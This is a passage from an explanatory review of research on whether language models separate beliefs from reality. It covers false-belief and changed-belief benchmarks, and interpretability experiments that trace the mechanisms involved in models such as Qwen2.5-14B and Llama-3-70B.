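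The phrase "I believe" may add to the problem. People often use it to make a cautious claim, as in "I believe the museum closes at five", and usually want to be told if they are wrong. "Mary believes" is less likely to be a request to check the facts. Models might therefore treat the two phrases somewhat differently even without special training. This doesn't excuse the error, because the question in KaBLE is explicitly about what the speaker believes.

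*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (August 2026) compares different ways of expressing a belief and finds that the accuracy gap between true and false claims changes in size, and sometimes in direction, with the wording. It attributes the errors on false claims to "task confusion", in which a model checks whether the claim is true when the question is about the belief. Adding a single instruction raised accuracy on false claims across the different groups of verbs. When models failed to confirm a false belief, they gave more weight to the words of the claim in their internal processing. Reducing that weight while the model wrote its answer recovered part of the lost accuracy in at least one open-weight model.

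An instruction can't give a model an ability it lacks, so at least some of the errors must come from how the model understands the question. But the improvement is weaker evidence that the model represents beliefs well, because the right answer to every KaBLE confirmation question is yes. An instruction that makes a model repeat whatever the user has just said would raise its score just as much. As with Sally, the remedy is to pair each question with one that has the opposite answer, for instance by asking whether the speaker believes something that contradicts what they said. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) takes another approach and looks inside the model for the mechanism that separates belief from reality.

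Neither finding identifies training as the cause. A model could confuse the two tasks because its makers rewarded it for correcting users, or because ordinary text contains many more discussions of whether a claim is true than of whether somebody believes it. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by putting the same questions to copies of a model saved before and after the training that rewards factual accuracy.

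In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on sentences in which a speaker states a fact and denies believing it, such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The models included Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and members of the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The example could be true, since it may be raining without the speaker believing it, but nobody can sensibly assert it. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out this puzzle in 1942. Repeating the first half of the sentence doesn't help a model, because it has to distinguish the fact from what the speaker believes.

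The models' judgments of such sentences mostly matched people's. They accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions. Their answers also depended on the situation. In one version, a speaker called Robin reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and adds the second half as her own comment. This makes sense because reading a sentence aloud doesn't commit her to believing it. Acceptance was 40 points higher in this version when the models answered without written reasoning, and 53 points higher with it. For an ordinary sentence, the same change in situation made a difference of only 15 points without written reasoning and 6 points with it.

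Zheng and colleagues also asked what a speaker could say when the evidence shows that something is true but she believes it is false. The models chose the false statement that matched her belief, so they did not make the true-state error. But when they had to infer the speaker's state of mind from the odd sentence, their answers didn't fit their own earlier judgements about what such a speaker would say. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and were applying a remembered rule, without reasoning about what the speaker believed.

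## How language models separate belief from reality internally

A model that has memorised a rule about Moore's paradox can give the same answer as one that works out what the speaker believes. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the difference by recording the numbers the model computes as it processes a story, changing some of them, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Reading and editing a model's internal state

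A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, for each one. At the start, the vector represents little more than the token itself. The model then passes it through a series of *layers*, and each layer adds something:

r_{ℓ+1} = r_ℓ + a_ℓ + m_ℓ.

Here r_ℓ is a token's vector when it reaches layer ℓ, a_ℓ is information brought in from other tokens, and m_ℓ is the result of a further calculation on that vector alone.

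*Attention heads* do the work of bringing in information. Qwen2.5-14B, a model that appears often below, has 48 layers with 40 heads each. From each token's vector, a head computes a *query*, which describes what information would be useful there, and a *key*, which describes what information is available there. The token at position t then takes information from an earlier token s in proportion to

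exp(q_t · k_s / √d),

where q_t is the query, k_s is the key and d is their length. The better the query matches the key, the more information the head copies. The model chooses its answer from the vector of the last token, so whatever it needs from the story has to arrive there.

In an *interchange intervention*, a researcher runs the model on two stories that differ in one respect. The researcher copies part of the model's internal state from the first run into the same place in the second, then lets the second run finish. If the copied part holds the marble's location, for example, the model's answer should change to the location in the first story.

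### Probes for what a character believes

Early studies mostly read the internal state with *probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's vectors. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct stories from BigToM, including the one about Noor the barista. Each story ended with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." For every attention head, they trained one probe to tell from the head's output whether the statement was true, and another to tell whether the main character believed it. The first probe worked on many heads outside the earliest layers. The second failed on most heads, but was more than 80% accurate on a group in the middle layers.

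A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the models used this information, Zhu and colleagues shifted the heads' outputs in the direction that their probes associated with false statements that Noor believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on the true-belief controls fell from 95% to 85%. The share of pairs it solved rose from 31% to 58%, so the shift did not merely make it favor a different answer. The result was less clear for DeepSeek-7B, whose false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74% while the share of pairs it solved barely changed, from 37% to 38%.

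*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended this method to models that process video. It reports that probes could read a character's belief from many attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video as the model processed events in a simple grid world.

### Lookbacks

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used interchange interventions to trace how a model gets from a story to an answer, which probes don't show. In each of its short stories, a set called CausalToM, two people each fill a container. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt explains that people have beliefs only about actions they performed or observed, and that the model should otherwise answer "unknown". Bob therefore believes that the bottle contains beer and has no belief about the cup. In a second version,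 extra sentences state who can observe whom.

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of the questions correctly in the basic version and 92% in the version with observers. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model had answered correctly.

According to Prakash and colleagues, the model doesn't link Bob directly to the word "beer". It gives each person, container and drink an *ordering label*, which marks it as the first or second of its kind in the story. When the question is what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model uses these labels as follows:

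1. In layers 20–34, the vectors for "Bob" and "bottle" hold the labels "first person" and "first container".
2. In layers 33–38, the vector for "beer" holds copies of both labels, together with its own label, "first drink".
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so copies of their labels also reach the last token by layer 34. Attention heads match them to the copies stored at "beer" and bring back the label "first drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
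4. The last token holds the label "first drink" through layers 34–52. Between layers 52 and 56, heads match it to the word with the same label and bring back "beer". This is the *answer lookback*.

A *lookback* thus requires two copies of a label, one stored beside information that may be useful later and one at the place where the model needs that information. Prakash and colleagues suggest that a model might learn to work this way because it processes the story before the question, so it is useful to store information in a form that the model can retrieve for whichever question follows.

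Their most convincing evidence is a wrong answer that the account predicts. In one pair of stories, the right answer to the first is "coffee", its second drink, and the right answer to the other is "tea", its first drink. The researchers copied the last token's vector from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is the first drink in the coffee story. The vector must therefore have held something like "first drink" at that stage, and not yet a particular word.

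In the version with observers, the model also has to treat Bob as knowing about Carla's drink if he can see her. The researchers took a story in which he can't see her, copied in parts of the model's internal state from a story in which he can, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the state at the sentence about who sees whom worked in layers 10–23, and copying it at the question worked after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied both. This would be expected if attention heads were matching a label at the sentence to a copy at the question, because changing only one would break the match. Prakash and colleagues call this step the *visibility lookback*. They suspect that it retrieves Carla's ordering label, but they could not confirm this with only two people in each story.

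The same overall pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct. With a third person, container and drink added, all three models still solved the basic version, but none reliably solved the version with observers.

Ordering labels may be only one of several ways a model finds the right word. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) proposes two others, in which the model looks for the group of words that contains the one in the question, or follows a pointer directly to the answer word.

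### Ignorance and outdated beliefs

Nobody in the main CausalToM stories has a false belief. Bob is right about the bottle and knows nothing about the cup, and the contents of both containers stay the same once he and Carla have filled them. A model can therefore give Bob's belief about the bottle by reporting what is in it. It can answer "unknown" about the cup from the fact that Carla filled it where Bob couldn't see her. These experiments show how a model connects people with the things they know about, but not how it keeps track of Sally's old belief after the marble moves.

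Prakash and colleagues came closer to Sally's situation when they tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, where someone replaces Noor's oat milk with almond milk. They took a version of Noor's story whose answer was "almond milk" and copied in the last token's vector from an unrelated story, whose answer was the first of its two states. Copying it in between layers 33 and 51 changed the answer to "oat milk", the first state in Noor's story. Copying it in after layer 59 produced the unrelated story's answer. They could also reverse the model's answer by copying in its internal state from a story with the opposite kind of belief. This worked up to layer 17 at the sentence about what Noor saw, and after layer 26 at the question.

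These steps are much like the ones in CausalToM, but Prakash and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. BigToM's stories are too irregular for some of the experiments. The labels also occupied quite different parts of the vectors in the two sets of stories, so the model seems to follow a similar procedure but encode the labels differently.

### A slot for the value and a router for the question

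The next step was to put a belief and a conflicting fact into the same text, as Steele, Wen and Han did in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. In their example, Anna believes a cup is blue, but it is red. A capable model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red", although models without instruction tuning needed a few worked examples first. Steele, Wen and Han investigated where the model keeps these two answers apart.

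The researchers used a method called Distributed Alignment Search to look for a small component of a vector that controls the answer, without changing the model. A component controls the answer if copying it from another run changes the answer as predicted. At the word for the colour, they found a component that controlled what the model said about Anna's belief. They then tested the same component on questions about reality. In Qwen2.5-14B, it controlled those answers 95% as well as the component found for reality questions did. Averaged over both directions, the figures were 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. A component reserved for beliefs should have had little effect on questions about the real colour. The researchers call the component they found a *value slot* because it holds a colour without marking it as believed or real.

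In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a probe trained on the same colour words identified with perfect accuracy whether each came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. This information was in the vector, but not in the part that controlled the answer.

The researchers found the separation at the last word of the question, in a component they call a *router*. To test it, they copied the router from an unrelated text, such as one about somebody who believes a bowl is green, into the plain question "The cup is", which models usually complete with the true colour. The models then always answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. They would have answered "green" if the router had carried a colour. When the researchers copied a router from a text about a fact into a question about Anna's belief, the models answered with the cup's true colour.

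Copying a component can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use that component, so the researchers also removed the routers during ordinary runs. Without the belief router, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96% to 0%. Without the reality router, its accuracy on reality questions fell from 100% to 2%. Removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect. The two routers were largely separate, since using one in place of the other produced at most 16% of the normal effect in the three main models.

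### Stated beliefs and beliefs inferred from what someone saw

Some examples state what Anna believes, while others require the model to infer it. For instance, Anna watches Ben paint the cup blue but doesn't see someone repaint it red, so her belief is out of date. In models without instruction tuning, the component that controlled stated beliefs and the one that controlled inferred beliefs each had 74% to 97% of its normal effect on the other kind. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the component for stated beliefs had 47% of its normal effect on inferred ones, while the component for inferred beliefs had 89% of its normal effect on stated ones.

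Only the inferred beliefs depended on what the character had seen. When the researchers changed which of two painters an observer saw, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of 200 cases. When the text stated a belief and they added a sentence after it about what someone saw, the answer never changed. They think the model infers the belief with a lookback like the one Prakash and colleagues described. But they tested this step only by editing the text, so they don't know which attention heads perform it.

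The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, would update a character's stated belief in light of new evidence. The model gave the object's new colour 91% of the time when the character saw someone repaint it, and the old colour 84% of the time when the character didn't. It was therefore fairly good at both updating a belief and leaving it outdated, but the researchers couldn't examine its internal state.

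Second-order beliefs seem to use the same slot. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the component for "Ben thinks" had 90% of its normal effect on questions of the form "Anna thinks Ben thinks". In Qwen2.5-14B, these nested questions had their own router. Each finding comes from a single model, and Steele and colleagues treat both as preliminary.

### Between 3 and 7 billion parameters

The researchers needed models that could work out what somebody believes from what they had seen, and small ones often couldn't. In their test, Anna and Ben each paint a cup, Carol sees only one of them do it, and the model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, and three with 7 billion succeeded whichever painter went last. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right partly by naming the latest colour, so its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on whether Carol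 saw the first or the last painter.

Models below 7 billion parameters may also have this ability. With four worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model again scored 87%, this time regardless of the order. But the examples did not help it keep a stated belief apart from a conflicting fact. The six models came from five families, and only Qwen was tested at both sizes, so some of the difference may also come from how companies train their models. Rivière and colleagues likewise found that models needed enough parameters and enough training text to do better than chance on false beliefs, and that this ability appeared relatively late in training.

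### Heads that register an outdated record

Sahin and colleagues asked whether models have mechanisms specifically for beliefs. They used stories closer to Sally's. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Its owner then moves it to Juniper Lane, so Alice should still look for it on Elm Avenue. In the true-belief control, she sees the owner move it. The researchers compared these stories with two tasks that have a similar structure but don't involve anyone's beliefs.

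In one task, someone photographs the truck before or after it moves, and the model has to say where the photograph shows it. The psychologist Deborah Zaitchik published a study of preschoolers' difficulties with such "false" photographs in 1990. The other task uses the programming language Python. After `b = a.copy()`, b is a separate copy of the list a, so a later change to a doesn't affect it. After `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so b changes too. The copied list stays the same when a changes, just as Alice's belief stays the same when she misses the move.

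The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from one prompt into another, and measured the change in

m = logit(predicted answer) − logit(correct answer).

A *logit* is the model's raw score for a possible next word. Each one-unit increase in m multiplies the odds of the predicted answer over the correct one by about 2.7.

To find attention heads that register whether Alice's belief is outdated, researchers paired stories that have the same answer for different reasons. For example, Alice might miss the truck moving from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane in one story, and watch it move from Juniper to Elm in the other. In both, she should look for it on Elm Avenue. Copying a head's output from the second story into the first should make no difference if the head carries only the answer. If it carries the fact that her belief is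 up to date, the copy should push the model towards Juniper Lane, even though that is the wrong answer in both stories. The heads with this effect were mainly in layers 29–35, while those that retrieved the answer itself were mainly in layers 36–46.

When both the answer and the status of the belief changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the two separate tests. Across all 1,920 heads, this sum had a correlation of 0.98 with the combined effect, while the separate effects had correlations of 0.81 and 0.72. In Google's Gemma-2-27B-it, the sum's correlation was 0.99.

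The heads that mattered for outdated beliefs were mostly the same ones that mattered for photographs and code. With negative effects set to zero, the correlation between heads' effects was 0.90 for beliefs and code, 0.85 for photographs and code, and 0.76 for beliefs and photographs. The same heads could still carry different signals in each task, so Sahin and colleagues tested this by adding a signal measured in one task to 22 belief-related heads during another.

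| Where the signal came from | Effect on beliefs (%) | Effect on photographs (%) | Effect on code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 68 | 36 |
| Photographs | 111 | 100 | 39 |
| Code | 75 | 23 | 100 |

Each column gives the effect as a percentage of the effect of that task's own signal. On belief stories, the signal from photographs shifted m by 23.2 logits, slightly more than the 20.9 from beliefs, and the signal from code shifted it by 15.6. Assigning the same signals to the wrong heads among the 22 shifted m by no more than 1 logit. The tasks therefore share part of their signal, but the weaker effects on photographs and code suggest that part of each signal is specific to its task.

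### From the signal to the answer

Sahin and colleagues next tested whether this signal determines where the later heads get their information. When Alice had missed the move, 26 heads in layers 42–46 gave more weight to the truck's old location than to its current one. When the researchers subtracted the average difference between false-belief and true-belief stories from the last token's vector, the heads favored the current location instead. Adding the difference to the vector in true-belief stories had the opposite effect.

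The answers changed less than the attention did. Adding the difference lowered accuracy on true-belief stories from 93% to 64%, but subtracting it lowered accuracy on false-belief stories only from 97% to 94%. A random change of the same size lowered false-belief accuracy to 95%. Restoring the 26 heads' original queries undid 21% of the shift in m on false-belief stories and 58% on true-belief stories, so redirecting these heads is only one of the ways the signal affects the answer.

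The outdated location also always came first in the stories, so the heads might have been responding to which location came first instead of which was outdated. The Python task separated these two explanations. There, the heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.85 with the distinction between a copy and a second name, and of at most 0.21 with any measure of position. Copying the heads' outputs between programs also still affected the answer when the correct answer was at the same position in both.

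In another Python test, only one item in the original list changed, so the copy still matched the rest. The heads' outputs depended on whether the question was about the copied list, but not detectably on whether the item asked about had changed. This suggests that "outdated" isn't quite the right description either. For Alice, it would be like a signal that her whole picture of the street is out of date, even if the question is about a shop that hasn't moved. This result is less certain than the main one because the outputs also varied with the item's position.

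### Whether the accounts describe one mechanism

| | Prakash and colleagues | Steele and colleagues | Sahin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main models | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Main kind of story | Two people fill different containers | A belief conflicts with a fact | Someone sees or misses a change |
| False beliefs in those stories | No | Yes | Yes |
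| What selects the answer | Ordering labels | Separate routers for belief and reality | A signal that a record is outdated |

All three accounts separate choosing which piece of information to use from retrieving the word. The best evidence for each comes from a similar experiment. Researchers copied the part that makes the choice from one story into another, and the model gave an answer from the second story rather than the first.

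The router and the outdated-record signal respond to different things. Steele and colleagues kept the story the same and changed whether the question was about Anna's belief or reality, while Sahin and colleagues kept asking about Alice and changed whether she had seen the truck move. A model needs to get both distinctions right, because it could make a true-state error either by treating a question about belief as one about reality or by failing to register that Alice hadn't seen the truck move.

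The researchers see their accounts as compatible. Steele and colleagues suggest that their router may be close to the copy of the label that a lookback keeps at the question. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their signal determines whether the model uses the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then retrieves that value. Nobody has yet tested whether these parts work together. Such a test should be feasible because all three teams studied some version of Qwen2.5-14B. For instance, a researcher could remove the belief router and check whether the outdated-record signal still affects the answer.

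### Whether "belief" is the right name

Much of this machinery is not specific to beliefs. A companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), used sentences in which a cup has one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, the past or a hypothetical situation. A router found for one of these contexts also worked for the others, and belief was no exception. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random component and 1 is the router's effect in its own context, its average effect in the other contexts was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B.

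The same three small models failed the test about what Carol saw. A model can therefore have a general way of separating what a painting shows from reality and still be unable to reliably work out what somebody believes.

Brain research suggests that people have more specialised machinery for tracking beliefs. Sahin and colleagues note that the right temporoparietal junction responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs or maps, although some researchers dispute the usual interpretation. The team found no comparable specialisation in the language models, so "keeping separate records" describes the parts they identified more accurately than "representing beliefs". A general method can also be applied to beliefs, so this doesn't make the models' answers about them any less correct.

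*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that runs experiments on other models, and one of its results may seem to support the idea that models have machinery for beliefs. The system tested a small model, Pythia-1B, on questions about facts and stated beliefs. In one example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is in New Jersey. Switching off one attention head reduced the model's accuracy about beliefs from 86% to 34%, while its accuracy about facts was still 71%. Switching off three other heads reduced its accuracy about facts from 78% to 21% but raised its accuracy about beliefs to 100%.

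However, the prompt states what James believes, so a model can answer every belief question correctly by repeating the place given in the prompt. The single head may help the model copy from the text, whether or not the text is about a belief. One could test this by replacing James with a misprinted ticket that gives the wrong city.

If models do have machinery specifically for beliefs, it may be at an earlier step, where they infer what a person could see. A model can determine what a photograph shows from whether someone took it before or after the truck moved. To determine what Alice believes, it has to infer what she could see from remarks about where she was and what she was doing. The visibility lookback was tested mainly on stories with explicit statements of who can observe whom, and Steele and colleagues studied this inference only by changing the text. How models infer access from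 ordinary events remains poorly understood, and they made many of their errors on FANToM at this step.

### How far the results extend

These experiments require access to a model's internal state, so they used openly available models, most of them much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Steele and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 also passed the test about what Carol saw, but could not check whether these models did so in the same way as the open ones.

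The stories are also short and regular. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates and one Python template, and Steele and colleagues mostly used sentences about colours. Prakash and colleagues chose cases the model had answered correctly, so their results explain its successes better than its failures. Sahin and colleagues have not yet tested whether the heads they found matter in ExploreToM's more varied stories.

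Having only two possible answers creates the same problem as the two boxes in Maxi's story. If a signal makes a model switch from the current location to the old one, it may point to Alice's own record, or it may only steer the model away from the current location. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding a third location, or giving Alice and Bob different outdated beliefs so that the model has to find the right person's record.

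Their stories also contain only one change. They did not test what happens when a character sees an object move and is later told, wrongly, that it is still in the old place. None of the three teams tested how a model finds a belief that someone has since given up, which would require the model to choose between two records for the same person.

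## Recalling what an actor believed before a change of mind

When Sally opens the box and finds the marble, her belief that it is in the basket becomes a superseded belief. In the notation of the update rule, the correct answer to a question about that belief is B_s(Sally, marble), what she believed at an earlier event s, which differs from her current belief, B_t(Sally, marble). A language model has to choose between two beliefs of the same person, and the wrong one usually comes later in the text.

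### Conversations with a planned change of mind

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) introduces DToM-Track, a benchmark that tests whether language models can recall what an actor believed before a change of mind. In one of its conversations, Alex wants to book a table at Bella's Bistro and assumes that same-day booking is possible. Ben, the manager, knows that the restaurant requires 24 hours' notice. Alex learns this at turn 4.

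The researchers produce the conversations and questions in four steps:

1. A language model writes a scenario with two characters. Each has a goal and some private information, and the scenario sets the turns at which somebody will change their mind.
2. Llama-3-70B plays both characters. Before each line it writes the speaker's inner speech, such as "I believe that...", which the other character never sees. At a planned turn, the speaker gets an instruction to replace one belief with another and to signal this with a phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realized".
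3. A program records each mental state, the turn at which it appeared and what it replaced, then uses this record to write multiple-choice questions.
4. Language models check that the planned changes took place and that the questions have clear answers. The researchers discard items that fail.

Alex's first belief was wrong from the start, like that of the child who expects crayons in the crayon box. The restaurant's policy never changes, so the reader only has to follow what Alex thinks about it.

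On average, six models correctly answered only 27.7% of the questions about what the actor believed before the change, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They answered 63.9% correctly when asked about the belief after the change, and 67.5% when asked when it changed. Even the benchmark's false-belief questions were easier than those about the earlier belief, at 44.7%.

| Model | Before the change (%) | After the change (%) | Gap (points) | When it changed (%) | False belief (%) |
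|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 15.6 | 55.0 | 39.4 | 53.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12.1 | 57.9 | 45.8 | 47.2 | 35.6 |
| Ministral-14B | 30.0 | 64.9 | 34.9 | 77.8 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.6 | 68.5 | 40.9 | 75.0 | 45.9 |
| Mistral Large | 40.0 | 65.7 | 25.7 | 75.1 | 51.7 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 40.9 | 71.3 | 30.4 | 76.1 | 59.2 |

### Answering as if the question were about now

The two smallest models did much worse than guessing. Guessing would get about 85 (25%) of the 340 questions about the earlier state right, but Llama 3.1-8B got 41 and Llama 3.2-3B got 53. A model that had simply lost track of the earlier belief should score about as well as guessing, so something must have drawn these two to a wrong option.

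The likeliest candidate is the updated belief, which is one of the wrong options in the example about Alex. Nguyen and colleagues don't report which wrong options the models chose, but their other scores allow a rough check. Suppose a model ignores the word "before" and answers as if the question were about the present. Llama 3.1-8B picks the current belief 57.9% of the time when that is the right answer. If it did so just as often here, and spread its other answers evenly over the three remaining options, it would get

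(100 − 57.9) / 3 = 14.0%

of the questions right. It actually got 12.1%. For Llama 3.2-3B the same calculation gives 15.0%, and the actual score was 15.6%. Both models therefore scored about as they would if they had ignored the word "before". Counting how often they chose the updated belief would settle the matter.

The calculation doesn't fit the larger models. It gives about 10% for Llama 3.3-70B and 11% for Mistral Large, but both scored around 40%, so they evidently took some account of the word "before".

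Nguyen and colleagues write that the difficulty persists in larger models and conclude that it reflects a limitation in representing and retrieving past states, not a lack of scale. The table shows that the difficulty persists, but not that scale is no help. Accuracy on the earlier belief was 29 points higher in the Llama model with 70 billion parameters than in the one with 8 billion, and accuracy on the current belief was 13 points higher, so the gap narrowed from 46 points to 30. The two models are different releases, so better training may explain some of the improvement.

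### What the 340 questions leave open

Only 340 of the benchmark's 5,794 items (6%) are about the state before a change. With so few items, GPT-4o-mini's score of 27.6% is indistinguishable from guessing. Not all of the 340 are about beliefs. Across the whole benchmark, only a fifth of the items are, and the rest cover intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The question template is also vaguer than the example about Alex. The model must give a character's belief or desire "before the update" at a given turn without being told what that belief or desire is about, and a character may have several beliefs at once.

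No people took the test, so it isn't clear how many of the errors come from such questions. Language models filtered the questions, and they may have trouble with superseded beliefs themselves. After filtering, 527 questions about the state after a change remained, but only 340 about the state before it. The models may have rejected good questions about the earlier state because they couldn't answer them, or there may have been fewer of those questions to begin with.

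Another group of questions in the benchmark is about a character's mental state at a particular turn. The six models averaged 50.1% on these, so asking about the past doesn't by itself explain scores as low as 27.7%. The later change of mind seems to matter, but the two groups of questions also differ in wording, and some of the turns asked about come after the change.

The models are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026, whose scores on this test could be very different.

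### Recency and interference

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two causes, both taken from research on human memory. *Recency* means that the latest information has the most influence on an answer. *Interference* means that several memories compete as answers to the same question. Interference is *retroactive* when new information disrupts the recall of old information, and *proactive* when old information disrupts the recall of new. Saying that Alex had always thought he needed to give 24 hours' notice would be retroactive interference.

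DToM-Track can't separate these causes because the updated belief both comes later than the old one and competes with it. In Alex's case the updated belief is also true, so a model that names it may be making the true-state error. Experiments on plain facts come closer to separating the causes.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models lists that repeatedly assigned new values to 46 categories, such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque". They then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. Every model did better overall on the first value, the opposite of what we would expect if recency were the main influence. With 300 values per category, the models recalled 25% of the first values and 3% of the latest.

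The two models that scored below chance on DToM-Track were also among the five worst at recalling first values. With three values per category, the average model recalled 94% of first values, Llama 3.1-8B recalled 59%, and Llama 3.2-3B recalled none. Model size accounted for 49% of the variation between models in recalling first values, but only 6% in recalling latest values. This fits the larger models' better scores on earlier beliefs. But some individual results are strange. Llama 3.2-3B supposedly recalled 76% of first values with 300 values per category, despite recalling none with three, which no account of forgetting would predict.

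Interference lowers accuracy even when the text gets no longer. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) asked models only for the latest value, and accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates. It also fell when they kept the total length constant, and most of the models' errors were outdated values.

*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of error when a variable is repeatedly reassigned. In 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors, the model gave an old value of the right variable. The model was nearly perfect on equally long texts with no reassignments. Leading models also failed when the updates were complex enough. After 2,048 operations in a log, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the current state correctly in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Both got all 40 right when given a summary of the final state.

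Guo and colleagues also tested whether recency alone affects a model's answers. Their dialogues included a remark that mentioned an old preference and made clear that it was out of date. When they moved this remark closer to the question, without changing any of the messages, Qwen2.5-7B gave an old value 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either version.

In DToM-Track the models favour the new belief, while in long lists they recall the first value better. One possible reason is that people in conversation announce a correction with a word such as "Actually", which is a cue to drop what came before, and the lists contain no such cues. Nguyen and colleagues plan to test the effect of these phrases by removing or weakening them.

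### Whether the earlier value is lost or merely passed over

A model may fail because the earlier value is no longer available to it, or because both values are available and it picks the wrong one. Most of the evidence favours the second explanation. *Lost with a Map* (2026) examined 304 updates in dialogues, using eight models and probes that chose between the old and the new value. The probes identified the old value at its original mention with 87–90% accuracy, and the new value at its mention with 89–94%. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the probe reads the model's internal state where the text gives the value. Probes for identifying the current value did little better than chance.

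*TEM* (Song, Zhuang and Shi, 2026) tested recall directly with users who keep moving house, for example from Shanghai to Chengdu and then to Suzhou. Sixty of its questions were about where a user lived just before the latest move. Four models answered between 58% and 97% of these correctly when given the full dialogue, and 97–100% when given instead a short list of facts in order, with each replaced fact labelled "historical". Llama 3.1-8B, the weakest model on DToM-Track's questions about earlier beliefs, improved from 58% to 98%.

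The labels helped the models pick the right address, since the models scored only 42–82% with the same ordered list unlabelled. They didn't give the answer away, because someone who has moved twice has two historical addresses. However, the scoring accepted any answer containing the right place, so a model could pass by listing several cities. The questions were also about facts, and a similar record for beliefs would have to show who held each one, as the time-ordered belief records in the next section do.

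Researchers could test how recency and interference affect belief tracking by changing one thing at a time in a single conversation. Adding more changes of mind without making the conversation longer would measure interference. Adding small talk after the change, or mentioning the old belief again just before the question, would measure recency. A story told out of order, with the new belief described before the old one, would show whether models report the belief described last or the one the actor holds now.

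Such a test should let models answer in their own words, because multiple choice can hide the kind of error they make. Guo and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B was about equally accurate in both formats on one test of changing preferences, but 82% of its wrong answers in free text were old preferences, compared with 29% under multiple choice.

### Changes of mind across five scenes

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DynToM, a benchmark with longer histories. Each of its 1,100 stories has five connected scenes with dialogue. GPT-4-Turbo first planned what the main character believes, feels, intends and does in each scene, and what causes each change. It then wrote the scenes to fit the plan, and human annotators rejected those they rated poorly.

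In one story, John teaches equipment operation at a community centre, and his colleague Beverly has a doctorate. At first, John believes Beverly may think less of him because he has less formal education. She praises his work, and in the second scene he believes she respects his skills. In the third, he worries that she now expects more of him.

There are 71 multiple-choice questions per story, of four kinds:

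- What is John's belief in scene 1?
- Does his belief change from scene 1 to scene 2, and if so, from what to what?
- Why does it change?
- How does it change across all five scenes?

Similar questions cover his emotions, intentions and actions. Ten graduate students, tested on 330 of the stories, averaged 77.7%. The ten models tested averaged 33.0%, and GPT-4o scored 64.0%. GPT-4o was almost as good as the students at naming a belief in a given scene (80.9% against 83.8%), but it scored only 44.5% on questions about how and why beliefs changed, where the students scored 77.6%.

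Questions about a single scene resemble DToM-Track's questions about the earlier belief, because four of the five scenes are followed by others and the wrong options include the character's beliefs in other scenes. Yet even Llama 3.1-8B scored 31.6% on these questions, which is better than chance with about eight options. The question names the relevant scene, and the scene's introduction often states directly what the character thinks or feels. This also suggests that models have less trouble when something in the text indicates which belief is relevant.

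Many of DynToM's changes aren't really changes of mind, because the new belief is compatible with the old one. John can believe both that Beverly respects his skills and that she expects more of him. Of the two changes above, only the one after her praise replaces a belief with one that contradicts it. A question about a "change" may only test whether the reader can tell which belief GPT-4-Turbo assigned to which scene.

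### The weakness in the middle

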